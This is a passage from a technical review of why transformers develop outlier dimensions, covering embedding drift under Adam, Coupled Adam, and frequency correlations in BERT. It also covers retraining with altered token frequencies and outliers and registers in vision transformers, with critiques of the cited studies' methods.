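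If the model in the example learned to predict 80%, 16% and 4%, all three average gradients would be zero, and so would Adam's average drift. The general argument has the same limit. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk prove that the mean can move under Adam, but not that it must keep moving in one direction. In their experiments, it seems to keep moving. With standard Adam, the mean embedding of a 125-million-parameter model was 1.10 units long after training on 5 billion tokens, 1.58 after 10 billion and 2.14 after 20 billion, in separate training runs. Learning the overall token frequencies early in training probably does not account for all of this growth. Hidden states also change as the model learns, which could keep the gradients from averaging to zero.

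The loss does little to prevent this drift. Adding any fixed vector $c$ to every output embedding shifts the mean embedding by $c$ and every logit by $c\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

### Experiments with Coupled Adam

Coupled Adam replaces the second moments of the embeddings with their average over the vocabulary and uses standard Adam for all other parameters. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk first trained GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, repeating each run with three random seeds, and then ran single comparisons with larger models of a more recent design. In the table, relative shift is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average embedding length.

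| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam | Relative shift, Adam | Relative shift, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20 billion | 3.03 | 2.97 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 2.68 | 2.65 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.433 | 2.448 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.257 | 2.273 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 2.278 | 2.277 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
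| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 2.131 | 2.129 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The shift nearly vanished in the smaller models and fell by about two thirds or more in the larger ones. This is strong evidence that token-dependent second moments cause most of the shift, because the change to the optimizer affects little else. Training the embeddings with gradient descent and momentum supports the same conclusion, since it kept the relative shift at 0.02 or below in the 125-million-parameter model, although the embeddings needed a learning rate 300 to 400 times higher.

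The effect on performance is less clear. The larger models did worse with Coupled Adam when trained on close to the compute-optimal amount of data, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute this to the larger batches used for these models, which meant fewer optimization steps. With four times as much data, Coupled Adam did better by 0.001 and 0.002, but these differences are too small to interpret from one run each.

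Cosine similarities between embeddings matched human judgements of word similarity much better. The average correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.57 in the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, and from 0.54 to 0.67 in the largest run. Some of this gain may be a measurement effect, because a large shared component makes differences between words harder to detect with cosine similarity, even if the model has learned them.

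Without the shared shift, the relation between an embedding's length and its token's frequency also reversed. In the same 125-million-parameter model, the correlation was −0.66 with Adam, where rare tokens tend to have longer vectors, and 0.77 with Coupled Adam, where common tokens do.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk consider their analysis consistent with the results of Yu and colleagues. The gradients of rare tokens are small, but Adam scales them up so much that they move the whole matrix. Either weakening those gradients or equalizing the second moments therefore reduces this excess movement.

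### Movement late in training

Bernas and colleagues measured how far embeddings move after the initial phase of training. For each token, they computed the average distance of its embeddings at a series of later checkpoints from their common centre. This distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency in four Pythia models and two SmolLM2 models, so common tokens tended to move less than rare ones. In EuroBERT, a family of multilingual text encoders, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

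Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same pattern, partly because the minimum and maximum distances in the larger model still changed slightly in the expected direction. They suggest two reasons for the difference. EuroBERT learns to predict masked tokens, with half the input masked, and its developers balanced the training data between languages, which may have reduced how much the most common tokens dominated. No controlled comparison supports either reason, and a correlation of 0.1 is more naturally read as no effect than as a weak one.

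The measure also records only distance, not direction. A rare token that jumps around a fixed point and one that drifts steadily could have the same average distance. The results are consistent with frequent tokens settling while rare ones continue to move, but they do not show that the rare tokens move together.

### From a shared shift to a single coordinate

These results support a link between token frequency and the geometry of the embedding matrix, but the frequency account must also explain why a few coordinates of the hidden state become extreme. A shared shift can point in any direction. If a mean embedding of length 2 is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, it adds only about 0.07 to each. The isotropy score cannot distinguish an even shift from a concentrated one because rotating the embeddings leaves the score unchanged. The relative shift cannot distinguish them either. The experiments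 on rare tokens and Coupled Adam therefore do not show whether the shift is concentrated in a few coordinates.

There is some reason to expect that it is not. The gradient of an output embedding is a multiple of the hidden state, so under gradient descent a dominant coordinate in the hidden state would also dominate the drift. Adam evens out such differences in size, and in this matrix it would tend to spread the drift over all the coordinates whose sign stays steady. (Its role in aligning outliers with single coordinates of the hidden state involves the weights of the whole network.)

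Hidden states can also influence the output embeddings through the gradient. A large coordinate in a hidden state produces large gradients in the same coordinate of every output embedding. An extreme coordinate in an embedding matrix could therefore have come from the hidden states.

Weight tying, the use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, is the most obvious way for the output side of a model to affect its hidden states. With tied weights, any shift that the softmax loss produces in the unembedding vectors also changes the vectors that enter the first layer. The component that all the embeddings share then becomes part of every token's starting vector. If this component had one large coordinate, the residual connections could carry it through the layers at the same index. Tying could also pass on frequency information, because the embeddings of common and rare tokens differ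 along the direction of the average hidden state.

When the input and output embeddings share one matrix, the input side contributes its own gradients. These need not sum to zero, so the mean embedding can drift even if the output gradients cancel. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this is why some shift remained in their largest Coupled Adam models, but they did not test the hypothesis. They cite a finding that large Pythia models, which do not tie their weights, have more isotropic embeddings than comparable models. Because Pythia's weights are untied, the softmax gradient derived above does not apply to its input embeddings, which also complicates the results of Bernas and colleagues.

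Weight tying cannot explain how the shift becomes concentrated in a few coordinates, because it copies the shift unchanged. A shift spread over hundreds of coordinates is still spread over them when it enters the first layer. Outlier dimensions also occur without tying. All eight models in the study by Macocco and colleagues have them in the last layer, and six of those models have separate input and unembedding matrices. BERT does tie its weights, but its input and output coordinates match less closely than they appear to, because another dense layer and LayerNorm stand between the last layer and the unembedding matrix.

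The most direct evidence against a simple transfer of outliers from the embeddings to later layers comes from BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected weights in its input embeddings and in the LayerNorm that follows them, but the outliers, which affect up to 95% of tokens, remained. The later layers of the trained model can therefore produce the outliers without a large value at the input. The experiment does not rule out that a shift in the embeddings may have led these layers to develop the outliers during training and then become unnecessary.

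Hidden-state anisotropy does not seem to depend on a long tail of rare tokens either. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports that the character- and byte-based models ByT5 and CANINE-c appear even more anisotropic than models that use subword tokens.

Coupled Adam offers a way to test whether the embeddings' shared shift causes outlier dimensions. It gives all tokens the same second moment in a given coordinate, but lets the second moment differ between coordinates and leaves the optimizer for the rest of the network unchanged. It therefore removes most of the frequency-driven shift while keeping the main conditions that favour outliers. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the embeddings and the models' performance but not outliers in the hidden states. If their Coupled Adam models have outlier dimensions as large as those of the standard models, the shared shift does not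 produce them. If the outliers are much smaller, the shift would be a serious candidate for an early cause.

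## Whether outlier activations track the frequency of the input token

The values at BERT's outlier coordinates vary with how common the current token is. Puccetti and colleagues found a correlation of up to about 0.5 between a token's frequency and the value at an outlier coordinate, and much weaker correlations at random coordinates. This is the most direct evidence that frequency affects the outliers as well as the embedding matrix. However, they probably calculated the correlation from raw frequencies, which are so skewed that a single very common token could produce a correlation of this size.

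### The correlation in each layer

Puccetti and colleagues ran the validation set of WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, through BERT-base. In each layer, they recorded the value $a_i$ at coordinate 308 or 381 for every token occurrence $i$. They paired it with $f_i$, that token's frequency in Wikipedia and the book collection, and computed the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

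$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

Every occurrence of "the" has the same $f_i$, so $r$ can only reflect differences between tokens, not how a coordinate's value at "the" changes from one sentence to the next.

Even in the layer where the correlation is highest, at 0.5, a linear fit on token frequency explains at most 25% of the variance in the coordinate's values. Excluding CLS and SEP did not change the overall trend.

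Puccetti and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates matter most in the layers where they follow frequency most closely. They removed each coordinate from one layer at a time and measured both MNLI accuracy in a fine-tuned model and the loss on masked tokens in the original model. They repeated this for RoBERTa-base. The last column of the table shows accuracy after removing the coordinate from every layer.

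| Coordinate | Correlation with frequency | Damage from removal in one layer | MNLI accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 381 in BERT | Near zero in the first and last layers, highest in layers 4 to 6 | Greatest in layers 4 to 6 | 73.2% (full model 84.5%) |
| 308 in BERT | High in early layers, low in late ones | Greatest in layers 10 and 11 | 81.4% (full model 84.5%) |
| 588 in RoBERTa | Highest in layers 2 to 4 and layer 10 | Greatest in early layers | 59.4% (full model 87.6%) |
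| 77 in RoBERTa | Lowest where removal does most damage | Greatest in layers 10 and 11 | 85.5% (full model 87.6%) |

Coordinates 381 and 588 do the most damage roughly in the layers where they correlate most with token frequency, while coordinates 308 and 77 show the opposite pattern. Including special tokens changes the details. For example, the correlation for coordinate 381 then stays high until layer 9.

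The RoBERTa results are less consistent than they appear in the table. According to the paper's discussion, removing coordinate 588 does the most damage in layers 4 to 6, but the appendix gives layers 1 and 2. In layer 4, removing coordinate 77 does more damage than expected from the pattern, and removing 588 does less. The token frequencies are also rougher, because Puccetti and colleagues had no access to two of the collections RoBERTa was trained on, and counted tokens in Wikipedia, books and an open copy of a web corpus.

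### How one token can set the correlation

Neither the main text nor the appendix on methods mentions taking the logarithm of frequency, so the correlations probably use raw frequencies. Consider five tokens whose counts follow Zipf's law, with activations invented for the example:

| Rank of token | Occurrences per billion | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 million | 6 |
| 10 | 9.2 million | 1 |
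| 100 | 920,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 92,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 9,200 | 4 |

From the second row down, the activation rises as the token gets rarer. Yet the correlation between count and activation is 0.76 over all five tokens, and −0.82 without the most common one. If the logarithm of the count is used instead, the correlation over all five is only 0.16.

In real text, the most common tokens have even more influence, because they have the highest frequencies and also occur most often in the sample. In an exact Zipf distribution over 30,000 tokens, the top token alone accounts for 76% of the variance in raw frequency. A coordinate that takes one value for that token and another for the remaining 29,999 would therefore have a correlation of 0.91 with raw frequency, even though it does not vary with frequency among those 29,999 tokens.

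With some random variation added, such a coordinate can match the result in BERT. The correlation is 0.5 if the gap between the two values is about 2.3 times the standard deviation of that variation. Using log frequency would lower the correlation to 0.27, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. It would be safer to average the activations for each token in the vocabulary and count every token once, or to repeat the calculation without the few most common tokens.

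This evidence does not prove that the correlation in BERT comes from one token. The trend persisted without CLS and SEP, so these two tokens cannot fully explain it. But "the", commas and full stops remained in the data, and any of them could have a large effect on $r$.

A control that averages over several random coordinates can show a correlation with frequency close to zero even if each coordinate's correlation is sizeable, because some may be positive and others negative. Ranking all 768 coordinates by the absolute size of their correlations would show whether 308 and 381 are exceptional.

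It is also unclear whether Puccetti and colleagues used absolute values. The main text refers to the "magnitude" of the activation, but the appendix describes taking the number at the outlier's index. For a coordinate with mostly negative values, raw and absolute values give correlations of opposite sign. Wei and colleagues found mostly negative values at coordinate 308, and a positive correlation with raw values like these would mean that common tokens have outliers of smaller magnitude.

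### Punctuation, function words and position

The most common tokens in English are nearly all punctuation marks or function words such as "the" and "of". A coordinate that marks either punctuation or words with little meaning of their own would therefore correlate with frequency. Wei and colleagues observed that the sharpest outliers occur at separators and commas, which is consistent with either kind of coordinate.

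Position is another confound, because CLS, SEP and full stops all tend to occur at particular places in the text. Puccetti and colleagues note that CLS and SEP could store information about position, and partly for this reason they repeat the analysis without those tokens. The repeated analysis still includes ordinary punctuation, such as full stops.

Comparing tokens that differ in frequency but play a similar role would help separate these explanations. A semicolon, for instance, is much rarer than a comma but has a similar function. If the outlier depends on frequency, its value at semicolons should be closer to its value at equally rare words, whereas if it marks punctuation, its value should be similar at semicolons and commas. Comparing common and rare nouns in the same position in a sentence would be another test. Puccetti and colleagues made no such comparison, and they acknowledge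 that they "cannot exclude the presence of covariates".

The claim that the correlation establishes "mutual influence" between token frequency and outliers goes too far. Activations in BERT cannot influence how often a word occurs in Wikipedia. A word's grammatical role could also affect both how common it is and how BERT represents it, which would produce a correlation even if frequency had no effect on the outlier.

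### When damage and correlation diverge

If outliers matter because they encode the frequency of the input token, removing them should do the most harm in the layers where they correlate most strongly with frequency. Coordinate 381 fits this prediction, but 308 contradicts it. Puccetti and colleagues treat the two coordinates as different types of outlier, one where damage rises with correlation and one where it falls, but an explanation that allows both can fit almost any result. The comparison also rests on only twelve layers per coordinate, and these are not independent, because each layer passes its vector on to the next.

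Removing dimension 308 could be most harmful in late layers for reasons unrelated to input frequency. Fewer layers remain to restore the lost value, and BERT may depend more on the dimension in layers 8 to 11, where that dimension's scaling factor is unusually large.

Removing the coordinate from layer 12, the last layer, raises the masked-token loss less than removing it from the layers just before, although the correlation is low there as well. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this is because no later layer uses the value. That is plausible, but it means that the damage depends partly on a layer's position, which makes it harder to interpret as a measure of what the coordinate encodes.

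BERT's last layers prepare its prediction, so dimension 308 could follow the frequency of the input token in early layers and that of the predicted token in later ones. Macocco and colleagues found that last-layer outliers play this kind of role in most of the newer models they studied. Correlating activations with the frequency of the input token would not detect this.

Puccetti and colleagues also argue that removing 308 does less harm than removing 381 on most tasks because fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers and so cancels part of the effect. But they removed the coordinate after fine-tuning, when the model could no longer adapt to the loss, so fine-tuning could have reduced the harm only by making the model less dependent on 308 beforehand. On two of the eight tasks, removing 308 did more harm than removing 381. The sentence similarity score fell from 89.0 to 56.9 without 308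 and to 78.1 without 381, although the results varied widely between runs.

The two coordinates may also partly substitute for each other. Removing 308 from every layer lowers MNLI accuracy by 3.1 points and removing 381 lowers it by 11.3, but removing both lowers it by 26.1. A coordinate may therefore look unimportant when removed alone because the other is still available.

In models fine-tuned on MNLI, the highest correlation between token frequency and either coordinate, 308 or 381, drops from 0.5 to 0.3. A linear fit to frequency then explains at most 9% of either coordinate's variance in any layer, yet removing both coordinates still lowers these models' accuracy by 26 points. Most of the variation in the two coordinates must come from something other than raw frequency, or from a nonlinear relationship with it.

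### Frequency in the rest of the hidden state

Other studies of BERT find strong effects of frequency when they look at whole hidden states, and these used log frequency. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, wanted to know in which layers a model detects an odd or ungrammatical word. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the hidden states of each layer, using 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of British English texts. They then measured how unlikely a new hidden state $y$ is under this distribution, which depends on its Mahalanobis distance from the mean $\mu$:

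$$d^2 = (y-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together. In the lower layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, common tokens lay near the centre and rare ones at the edge, and a token's unlikelihood correlated strongly with its log frequency in 5,000 further sentences. The correlation weakened in higher layers. A weak correlation remained in the final layer of BERT and RoBERTa, but it disappeared in XLNet.

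The distribution partly explains this. Common tokens supply most occurrences, so the distribution fits the region where they lie, and rare tokens in a different region come out as unlikely. Li and colleagues plotted hidden states from RoBERTa in layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the rarest 20% of tokens occupied a separate region in all four. They could not explain why the correlation falls in the upper layers despite this separation.

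The large values in outlier dimensions cannot by themselves explain this result, because Mahalanobis distance corrects for the scale of each coordinate. Multiplying coordinate 308 by 100 for every token would leave all the distances unchanged. The lower layers therefore separate common from rare tokens in a way that does not require extreme values.

Puccetti and colleagues describe their results as consistent with this pattern of stronger frequency effects near the input, and name coordinates 381 and 588 as examples. But they also report that the correlation at 381 is close to zero in the first layers. Coordinate 308 fits the pattern better, because its correlation is high in the early layers and low in the late ones.

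Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) measured how much a word's vector changes between contexts in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*. For each of 500 words, they computed BERT-base vectors for ten occurrences by averaging the last four layers, then found the smallest sphere containing all ten. The sphere's radius correlated with log frequency at 0.63. Common words were also harder to identify from their vectors. A simple classifier made errors on 40% of words with more than 10 million occurrences in the training data, but on only 3% of words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences.

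This is compatible with the finding that common tokens lie near the centre, because Zhou and colleagues compared occurrences of the same word, while Li and colleagues compared every token with the overall mean. The vectors for "the" can vary a great deal and still lie in the region where most of the model's token vectors lie.

Zhou and colleagues also considered confounds. Common words tend to have more meanings, and the classifier made errors on 34% of words with more than ten senses, compared with 4% of words with one. Common words may also occur in more varied contexts. To control for context, they put the names of countries into identical sentences, such as one about wanting to visit a country and try its food. Names of countries in Africa, Oceania, Central America and the Caribbean, which they expected to be rarer in the training data, still had radii 10 to 15% smaller than those of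 North American countries.

In another test, they inserted 500 random words into the same 30 sentences and trained a classifier to recognize the sentence from the word's vector. It made errors on 4.5% of words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times and on less than 0.07% of those that occurred more than 100,000 times. BERT evidently stores more information about the context in the vectors of common words.

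The sentences were identical, so differences in context cannot explain these results. This makes it more credible that frequency affects BERT's hidden states than the correlations at dimensions 308 and 381 do alone. Zhou and colleagues show that BERT treats common and rare words differently, but they did not break their results down by coordinate, so the outliers may have nothing to do with the difference. Researchers could use the same design to test the outliers by inserting common and rare nouns into identical sentences and recording the values at 308 and 381.

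A difference inside the model may also have no effect on how it does a task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models a copying task with tokens from four frequency bands. For each band, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to do the task. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found with one band generally helped with the others. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look at single coordinates, but their result is a reason not to infer a coordinate's function only from its correlation with frequency.

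### Evidence from decoder models

No published study appears to have repeated the layer-by-layer test at single outlier coordinates in models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest is an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which examines the first principal component, the direction along which hidden states vary most, in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Because of massive activations, this direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers. It can combine several coordinates, so it is only a rough substitute for an outlier dimension.

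The result partly resembles the one for BERT. In layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, the size of a hidden state's component along this direction had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with token frequency, over 65,535 tokens. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so a few extremely common tokens cannot dominate it as they can a Pearson correlation on raw counts. At the first position in the text, however, the correlation was −0.62, so more frequent tokens tended to have smaller components there.

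Delisle and Tan then tried to predict the log frequency of the current token from the hidden state and tested the predictions on separate articles. The table shows the share of variance explained ($R^2$).

| Model | First principal component only | Full hidden state | Hidden state without that component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.000 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.002 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
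| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.915 | 0.916 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.003 | 0.942 | 0.938 |

The other three models gave similar results. Token frequency can be predicted easily from the hidden state, but the dominant direction contributes almost nothing to the prediction. In every model, some random directions predicted log frequency better than the dominant direction did.

For Pythia-1.4B, $R^2$ is only 0.002 although the rank correlation is 0.54, probably because a few tokens have enormous values along this direction. Those values dominate the least-squares fit, so the small differences among the remaining tokens have little effect on $R^2$. The rank correlation reflects those differences because it gives every token equal weight. In this model, frequency seems to be related to the moderate variation along the dominant direction, while something else determines the extreme values.

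A coordinate is an outlier because of its extreme values, so this is evidence against extending the frequency explanation to these models, at least for input tokens. It doesn't overturn the finding in BERT, where outliers affect most tokens rather than a few. Delisle and Tan also tested only one layer per model, and a single coordinate could track frequency even when the dominant direction does not.

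## What happens when the frequency distribution is altered or absent

Token frequency correlates with outlier activations, but this does not show that frequency causes the outliers. A stronger test is to train a new model on text with altered token frequencies. When Puccetti and colleagues did this with BERT, removing outliers did almost no damage to the model, but their changes also made the text much harder to learn from. Several models that never process words also have outlier dimensions, so skewed word frequency cannot be necessary for outliers in every transformer.

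### Three BERT models trained on altered text

Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of BERT-medium for 327,500 steps on sequences of 256 tokens. All three started from the same weights and differed only in the text they received:

- The sentence model saw a SEP token after every sentence.
- The chunk model saw a SEP only at the end of each 256-token sequence, which made SEP about ten times rarer.
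- The replacement model saw a SEP after every sentence, but in text where rare tokens had taken the place of many common ones.

SEP therefore made up about 0.4% of the chunk model's text and roughly 4% of the sentence model's. After pretraining, Puccetti and colleagues fine-tuned each model on MNLI and removed one outlier dimension at a time from all layers. MNLI has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%.

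| Model | Full accuracy | Without the more damaging outlier | Without the other outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% (378) | 78.8% (281) |
| Chunk | 79.2% | 47.4% (378) | No clear effect (281) |
| Replacement | 76.8% | 74.4% (362) | 75.8% (353) |

The largest loss was 12.7 points in the sentence model, 31.8 in the chunk model and 2.4 in the replacement model. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that the token distribution contributes to outliers, and that SEP accounts for part of the effect because it is so common.

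Coordinate 378 became the main outlier in two of the models but not in the replacement model. Since those two models were trained on different text, the starting weights probably influence where an outlier forms. The text must matter too, unless the replacement model differed because of randomness in training.

### The replacement rule

The rule applies to regular tokens that each make up more than 0.001% of the training corpus, or one token in 100,000. In the replacement model's text, random tokens from below this threshold replaced some occurrences of these common tokens. The paper is ambiguous about how many, because it gives the figure of 50% twice in one sentence. Most likely each occurrence had a one-in-two chance of replacement, but read literally, the sentence could also mean half of a half, or one in four.

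The next table shows the effect the first reading would have on 30,000 tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, assuming all rare tokens are equally likely as replacements. Under these assumptions, the threshold falls near rank 9,200.

| Original rank | Share of text before | Share of text after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.092% | 0.046% |
| 9,000 | 0.0010% | 0.0005% |
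| 10,000 | 0.0009% | 0.0031% |
| 30,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0024% |

The distribution stays skewed under this rule. The most common token is still 100 times as common as the token at rank 100, because both lose half their occurrences. The tokens just above the threshold become the rarest in the vocabulary, and the ratio between the most common and rarest tokens falls from 30,000 to about 9,200. The share of originally rare tokens changes more, rising from 11% of the text to 55%. SEP keeps its full share of about 4%, which makes it nearly as common as the most common regular token.

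The replacements also add a lot of noise. Common tokens make up about 89% of the original text, so replacing half of them puts a random token in about 45% of positions. Even a model that could work out every original token would have an average loss of about 5 on masked tokens, because it could not predict the random replacements. BERT-base's loss on normal text is 2.30.

### Whether the result supports the frequency account

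The argument for frequency depends on the size of the change. Removing the replacement model's worst outlier did less than a fifth of the damage that removing the sentence model's did, even though the replacement model was only 2.8 points less accurate. The two models had the same architecture, starting weights and number of training steps, and both were trained on plenty of separators. Something about the replaced tokens evidently made the model depend less on single coordinates.

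The noise in the training text may have caused the reduction. BERT comes to depend on its outliers gradually, and in the MultiBERTs runs the damage from removing them grew until about a million steps. A model that learns more slowly from noisy text could therefore resemble an earlier checkpoint of a normal model. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reduction may come from the model being worse. They could have checked this by removing the outliers from a checkpoint of the sentence model that scored about 76.8%.

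The chunk model is harder for the frequency account to explain. If outliers form because tokens like SEP are so common, making SEP ten times rarer should have weakened them, but the damage from removing coordinate 378 more than doubled. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one outlier relies on it more. That could be true, but the replacement model saw as many SEPs as the sentence model and depended on its outliers least of all. Across the three models, the number of separators does not predict the damage. (SEP was still among the most common tokens in the chunk model's text, so the experiment does not show what would happen without it.)

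Puccetti and colleagues pretrained each version only once. When they fine-tuned BERT-base five times, MNLI accuracy with both outliers removed had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and accuracy probably varies more between pretraining runs. After ablation, the sentence and chunk models differ by 19.5 points, in a direction we would not expect from the frequency account. If that gap is partly chance, the gap between the sentence and replacement models could be too. They also tested only one frequency threshold, so we cannot tell whether a larger change in frequencies would have had a larger effect.

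They also removed the outliers one at a time. In BERT-base, removing both lowers performance by almost twice the sum of the separate drops. The replacement model has two outliers of similar importance, which may be able to substitute for each other, so removing both might have lowered performance by considerably more than 2.4 points.

Accuracy after ablation measures how much a model needs a coordinate, not how large the coordinate is. Coordinates 353 and 362 were presumably large, since Puccetti and colleagues define outliers partly by magnitude, but the paper does not report how their size compared with that of 378 in the other models. The replacement model may therefore have had large outlier dimensions that it did not need, rather than no outliers.

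### A cleaner experiment

The experiment lacks a control that would be easy to add. A fourth model could receive text in which the same number of common tokens are replaced, but with tokens drawn at random from the common ones in proportion to their frequency. This text would be about as noisy as the replacement model's but would keep the original token frequencies. If outliers were as harmless in the fourth model as in the replacement model, noise would explain the result better than the change in frequencies.

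A better intervention would flatten the frequencies without losing information, by splitting each common token into interchangeable copies and picking one at random at every occurrence. In the Zipf example, the most common token would need 919 copies for each to make up 0.01% of the text. Capping every token at 0.01% would add about 6,400 vocabulary entries and reduce the frequency ratio between the most and least common tokens from 30,000 to about 33. The model would have to learn that the copies mean the same thing, because each would start with its own random embedding.

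This design could also separate the two meanings of frequency. Splitting only the input tokens would change how often the model reads each token, and splitting only the output tokens would change how often each is the correct answer. The model would need separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Splitting the output tokens would add an unavoidable amount to the loss, because no model can predict which copy is randomly chosen, but that amount is easy to calculate and subtract.

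Splitting a common token into several copies may not remove the effect of word frequency. The model could learn that all the copies of "the" are equivalent and give them nearly identical hidden states, and "the" would still be a very common word. If outliers survived the splitting, that would be evidence against explanations based on the gradients of individual tokens, but the outliers could still be a response to common words.

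Researchers would need to test any intervention from several starting points and with several degrees of flattening. They should record the size of the largest activations throughout training and remove outliers both individually and together. If outliers shrank steadily as the distribution became flatter, that would be strong evidence that frequency is a cause.

### Outliers in vision transformers

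Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and use a learned linear map to turn each patch's pixel values into a vector. They have no vocabulary, and therefore no token frequencies.

Puccetti and colleagues looked for outliers in ViT-base, a Google vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k images. Two coordinates, 187 and 759, met their criteria for size and consistency. They removed these coordinates from versions of the model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes.

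| Coordinates removed | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 92.5% |
| 759 | 98.6% | 92.3% |
| 187 | 98.6% | 90.5% |
| 187 and 759 | 98.5% | 84.9% |
| Two random coordinates | 98.6% | 92.4% |

Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.6 points, whereas the losses from removing each one separately add up to only 2.2 points. This again shows that testing one coordinate at a time can miss much of their combined effect. Removing both barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that the model can tolerate their removal there because ten classes are so easy to tell apart.

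The ablation may understate how much ViT depends on these coordinates. ViT uses pre-LN, so zeroing a coordinate's LayerNorm parameters removes it from the blocks' normalized input but leaves it in the residual stream.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found a similar concentration. In the tenth attention layer of a vision transformer, more than 99% of outlier values fell in ten coordinates, notably 43 and 48. They also trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes have roughly equal numbers of images. Its largest activation averaged 358.5, and its kurtosis, averaged over layers, was about 1,018. The model developed these extreme outliers without a skewed input vocabulary or strongly skewed output labels.

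Bondarenko and colleagues removed most of the outliers by adding a LayerNorm directly after the patch embedding. The largest activation fell to 81.1 and the kurtosis to about 25. Accuracy stayed about the same (80.98%, compared with 80.75% before), and accuracy after compression to 8 bits rose from 69.2% to 79.6%. The images were the same in both cases, so the outliers depended heavily on where the model normalizes its vectors. Language models have also lost their outliers after changes to normalization or the optimizer.

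MAE is trained without classes, by reconstructing the pixels in missing parts of an image. Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in MAE's large version, but they did find that coordinate 927 has uniformly large values for every patch, which makes it an outlier dimension by most definitions. The gradient argument about rare tokens cannot explain this, because MAE has no softmax over a vocabulary and so no rare tokens for the gradient to push away.

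Other image models have massive activations or similar values. Sun and colleagues found fewer than four extreme values in the large versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reviews reports that extreme values recur at fixed coordinates across the whole image in diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

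### Background patches and high-norm tokens

One possible defence of the frequency account is that image patches also have a skewed frequency distribution. Patches of plain sky or wall may be common in images, as commas are in text. Bondarenko and colleagues did find outliers concentrated near the edges of images, where there is usually background.

The most detailed evidence on background patches concerns outlier tokens rather than outlier coordinates. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the norm (length) of each patch's final vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of patches had norms above 150. These patches closely resembled their neighbours, so they carried little information that the model could not get elsewhere.

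Darcet and colleagues infer that the model discards the local content of redundant patches and uses their high-norm vectors to store information about the whole image. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7% of normal vectors but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. When the task was to identify the type of aircraft in an image from a single patch vector, accuracy was 79.1% with high-norm vectors and 17.1% with normal ones.

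They then gave the models extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The high-norm patches disappeared, and performance stayed about the same or improved. Sun and colleagues found that the massive activations in a DINOv2 model with registers occur only in register 3. Registers resemble CLS or SEP in BERT, since they are present with every image and have no content of their own. All the registers appear equally often, so frequency cannot explain why the extreme values occur in register 3 rather than another.

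A large norm can come from one huge coordinate or from many moderately large ones, so these results are not direct evidence of outlier dimensions. The studies also did not test whether common patches have larger activations, because none counted how often similar patches occur. A patch can look like its neighbours and still be unusual across the whole collection of images. Background patches do not explain the uniform values in MAE well, since those values appear at every patch.

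Image statistics cannot fully explain high-norm patches. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them, although the smaller models would have been exposed to any skew in the images too. The patches appeared after about a third of training. The earlier DINO model had none, and Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspect of training was responsible.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that produce high-norm tokens and removes the outliers by editing those neurons' activations. Comparisons between models still depend on how outliers are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers, so every model has some, however small their norms are.

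### CLIP and the diversity of training data

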